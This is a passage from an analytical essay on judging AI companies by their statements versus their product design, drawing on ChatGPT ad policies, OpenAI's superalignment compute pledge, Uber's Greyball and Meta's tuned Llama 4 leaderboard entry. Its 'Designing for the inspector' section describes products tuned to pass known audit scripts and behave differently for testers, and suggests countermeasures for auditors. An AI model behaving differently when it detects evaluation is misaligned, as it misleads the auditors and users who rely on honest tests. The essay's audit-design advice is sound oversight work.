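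Several of OpenAI's promises applied only "during our test", though readers can easily mistake them for permanent ones. In February it kept ads away from topics like health and politics. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, reported that in August it began to allow some health and finance ads, having changed its rules four times since March. This was not a breach, because OpenAI had said from the start that it would "expand responsibly". A spokesperson had also said that the next round of testing would include logged-out users, according to AdExchanger's *I asked ChatGPT where my ads were but it was wrong*. Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, noticed the day after the launch that OpenAI had reserved the right to add new formats and new ways for businesses to reach people, and compared the resulting gap to a hole big enough for a truck.

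Not every change has loosened the rules. OpenAI said in February that it chose ads partly from people's past chats. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that by the end of August the company was choosing them from the current conversation and not from past chats or memories. OpenAI may have changed its policy, or it may apply different rules in different markets.

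OpenAI's *Ad policies* also single out conversations that show grief, loneliness or an unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, apparently to keep ads out of them. This is a much better commitment than a general promise to put users first, because anyone can test it by scripting such conversations and counting the ads. One ad could be a mistake by the software that recognises these topics, but frequent ads would be a breach.

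OpenAI's promise not to optimise for time spent is the hardest to check, and advertising has made it more expensive to keep. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that advertisers pay OpenAI per thousand ad views or per click, through an auction weighted by relevance. Longer conversations give OpenAI more places to put ads. Keeping the promise would therefore be stronger evidence of OpenAI's intent now than before it introduced ads, but only its internal records could show whether it has done so.

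In a March progress report, OpenAI said that the ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics", but it didn't explain what the metrics were or give any numbers, so the report doesn't help much.

### What the product cannot show

In January, OpenAI wrote that people might soon be able to ask an ad questions before buying. ChatGPT's ads in February were small sponsored links under answers and showed no sign of this feature. In September, OpenAI announced a test of "Sponsored Agents" in *Reimagining advertising with AI*, which let people chat with a business's agent after clicking its ad. The January statement was therefore better evidence of OpenAI's plans for ads than the February design.

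The privacy principle also may not cover the new format. OpenAI promised to keep "conversations with ChatGPT" private from advertisers, but it could argue that a chat with a hotel's agent is not one. Users might not notice the difference. An investigator should ask what the business receives from these chats and whether people know this before they start typing.

Product design also doesn't reveal anything about systems a company hasn't released or options it rejected. A company might have built and scrapped a more manipulative companion, or a safer one. A chatbot also looks the same whether its maker guards the model's weights well or leaves them open to any employee. On these subjects investigators need statements, preferably ones that have been independently checked. Anthropic's plan to show outside reviewers a nearly complete risk report is promising for that reason, although its current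 models don't yet require such a review.

A precise commitment isn't always enough evidence of how a company will spend on research. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on controlling superintelligent AI. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received that much. Outsiders couldn't have measured the team's share by examining ChatGPT.

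### Designing for the inspector

Companies that know what inspectors look for can arrange for them to see it. A clear example is Uber's Greyball software, which The New York Times exposed in 2017. Uber used it to identify officials trying to catch its drivers operating illegally, and showed them a version of the app with fake cars or none at all. An official who recorded every screen would have documented a product that ordinary passengers never saw.

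In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 model in LMArena, a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two replies. That version was tuned for conversation and differed from the one Meta released. Meta had labelled it experimental, but LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

Scores based on published documents have a similar problem. Wang and colleagues point out that companies control their own scores by deciding what to publish. This is partly intentional, because it encourages openness, but a company could also gain several points by hiring a good writer. A company could judge its safety documents by press coverage, as TikTok did with its teenage time limit.

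A company can also improve the specific behavior that auditors measure. Suppose researchers publish a list of goodbyes they use to test companion apps, and an app's maker trains its characters to answer each one politely. Users benefit, but a company that wanted to keep people talking would make this change just as readily as one that didn't, so passing the test is now weak evidence of what the company wants.

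Auditors can keep part of the script secret and vary the rest. For example, a tester can end a conversation by typing that her phone is about to die instead of saying good night. A company that cared only about passing the test might not have trained its product for that message. Auditors should also use some accounts with a history, because a new account on a freshly reset phone is easy to recognise. If real users volunteer recordings that look much worse than the audit, the company may be treating auditors differently, or the product may get worse the longer people use it.

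The table shows which kind of evidence an investigator should trust more in common situations.

| Situation | Trust more | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is vague and the feature reaches every user | Design | Almost any company would make the statement |
| The company chose the feature over an easy alternative and kept it after complaints | Design | Its choices cost it more than its words |
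| The company admits something that damages it | Statement | It had little reason to invent the admission |
| The claim concerns data on the company's servers, and a regulator can punish a false one | Statement, until someone finds contrary evidence | The screen can't show what happens to the data |
| The question is about future plans or unreleased systems | Statement, especially if it is specific | Design evidence doesn't exist yet |
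| The company withdraws a promise at a cost to its reputation | The withdrawal, over the original promise | It describes what the company now intends |
| A model sometimes breaks a published rule | Neither, until the auditor has tested rival models and later versions | Training may have failed, or the rules may conflict |
| Only internal records could show whether the company kept its promise | Neither | The product would look the same either way |
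| The company knew the test in advance | Neither | It could pass whatever it wanted |
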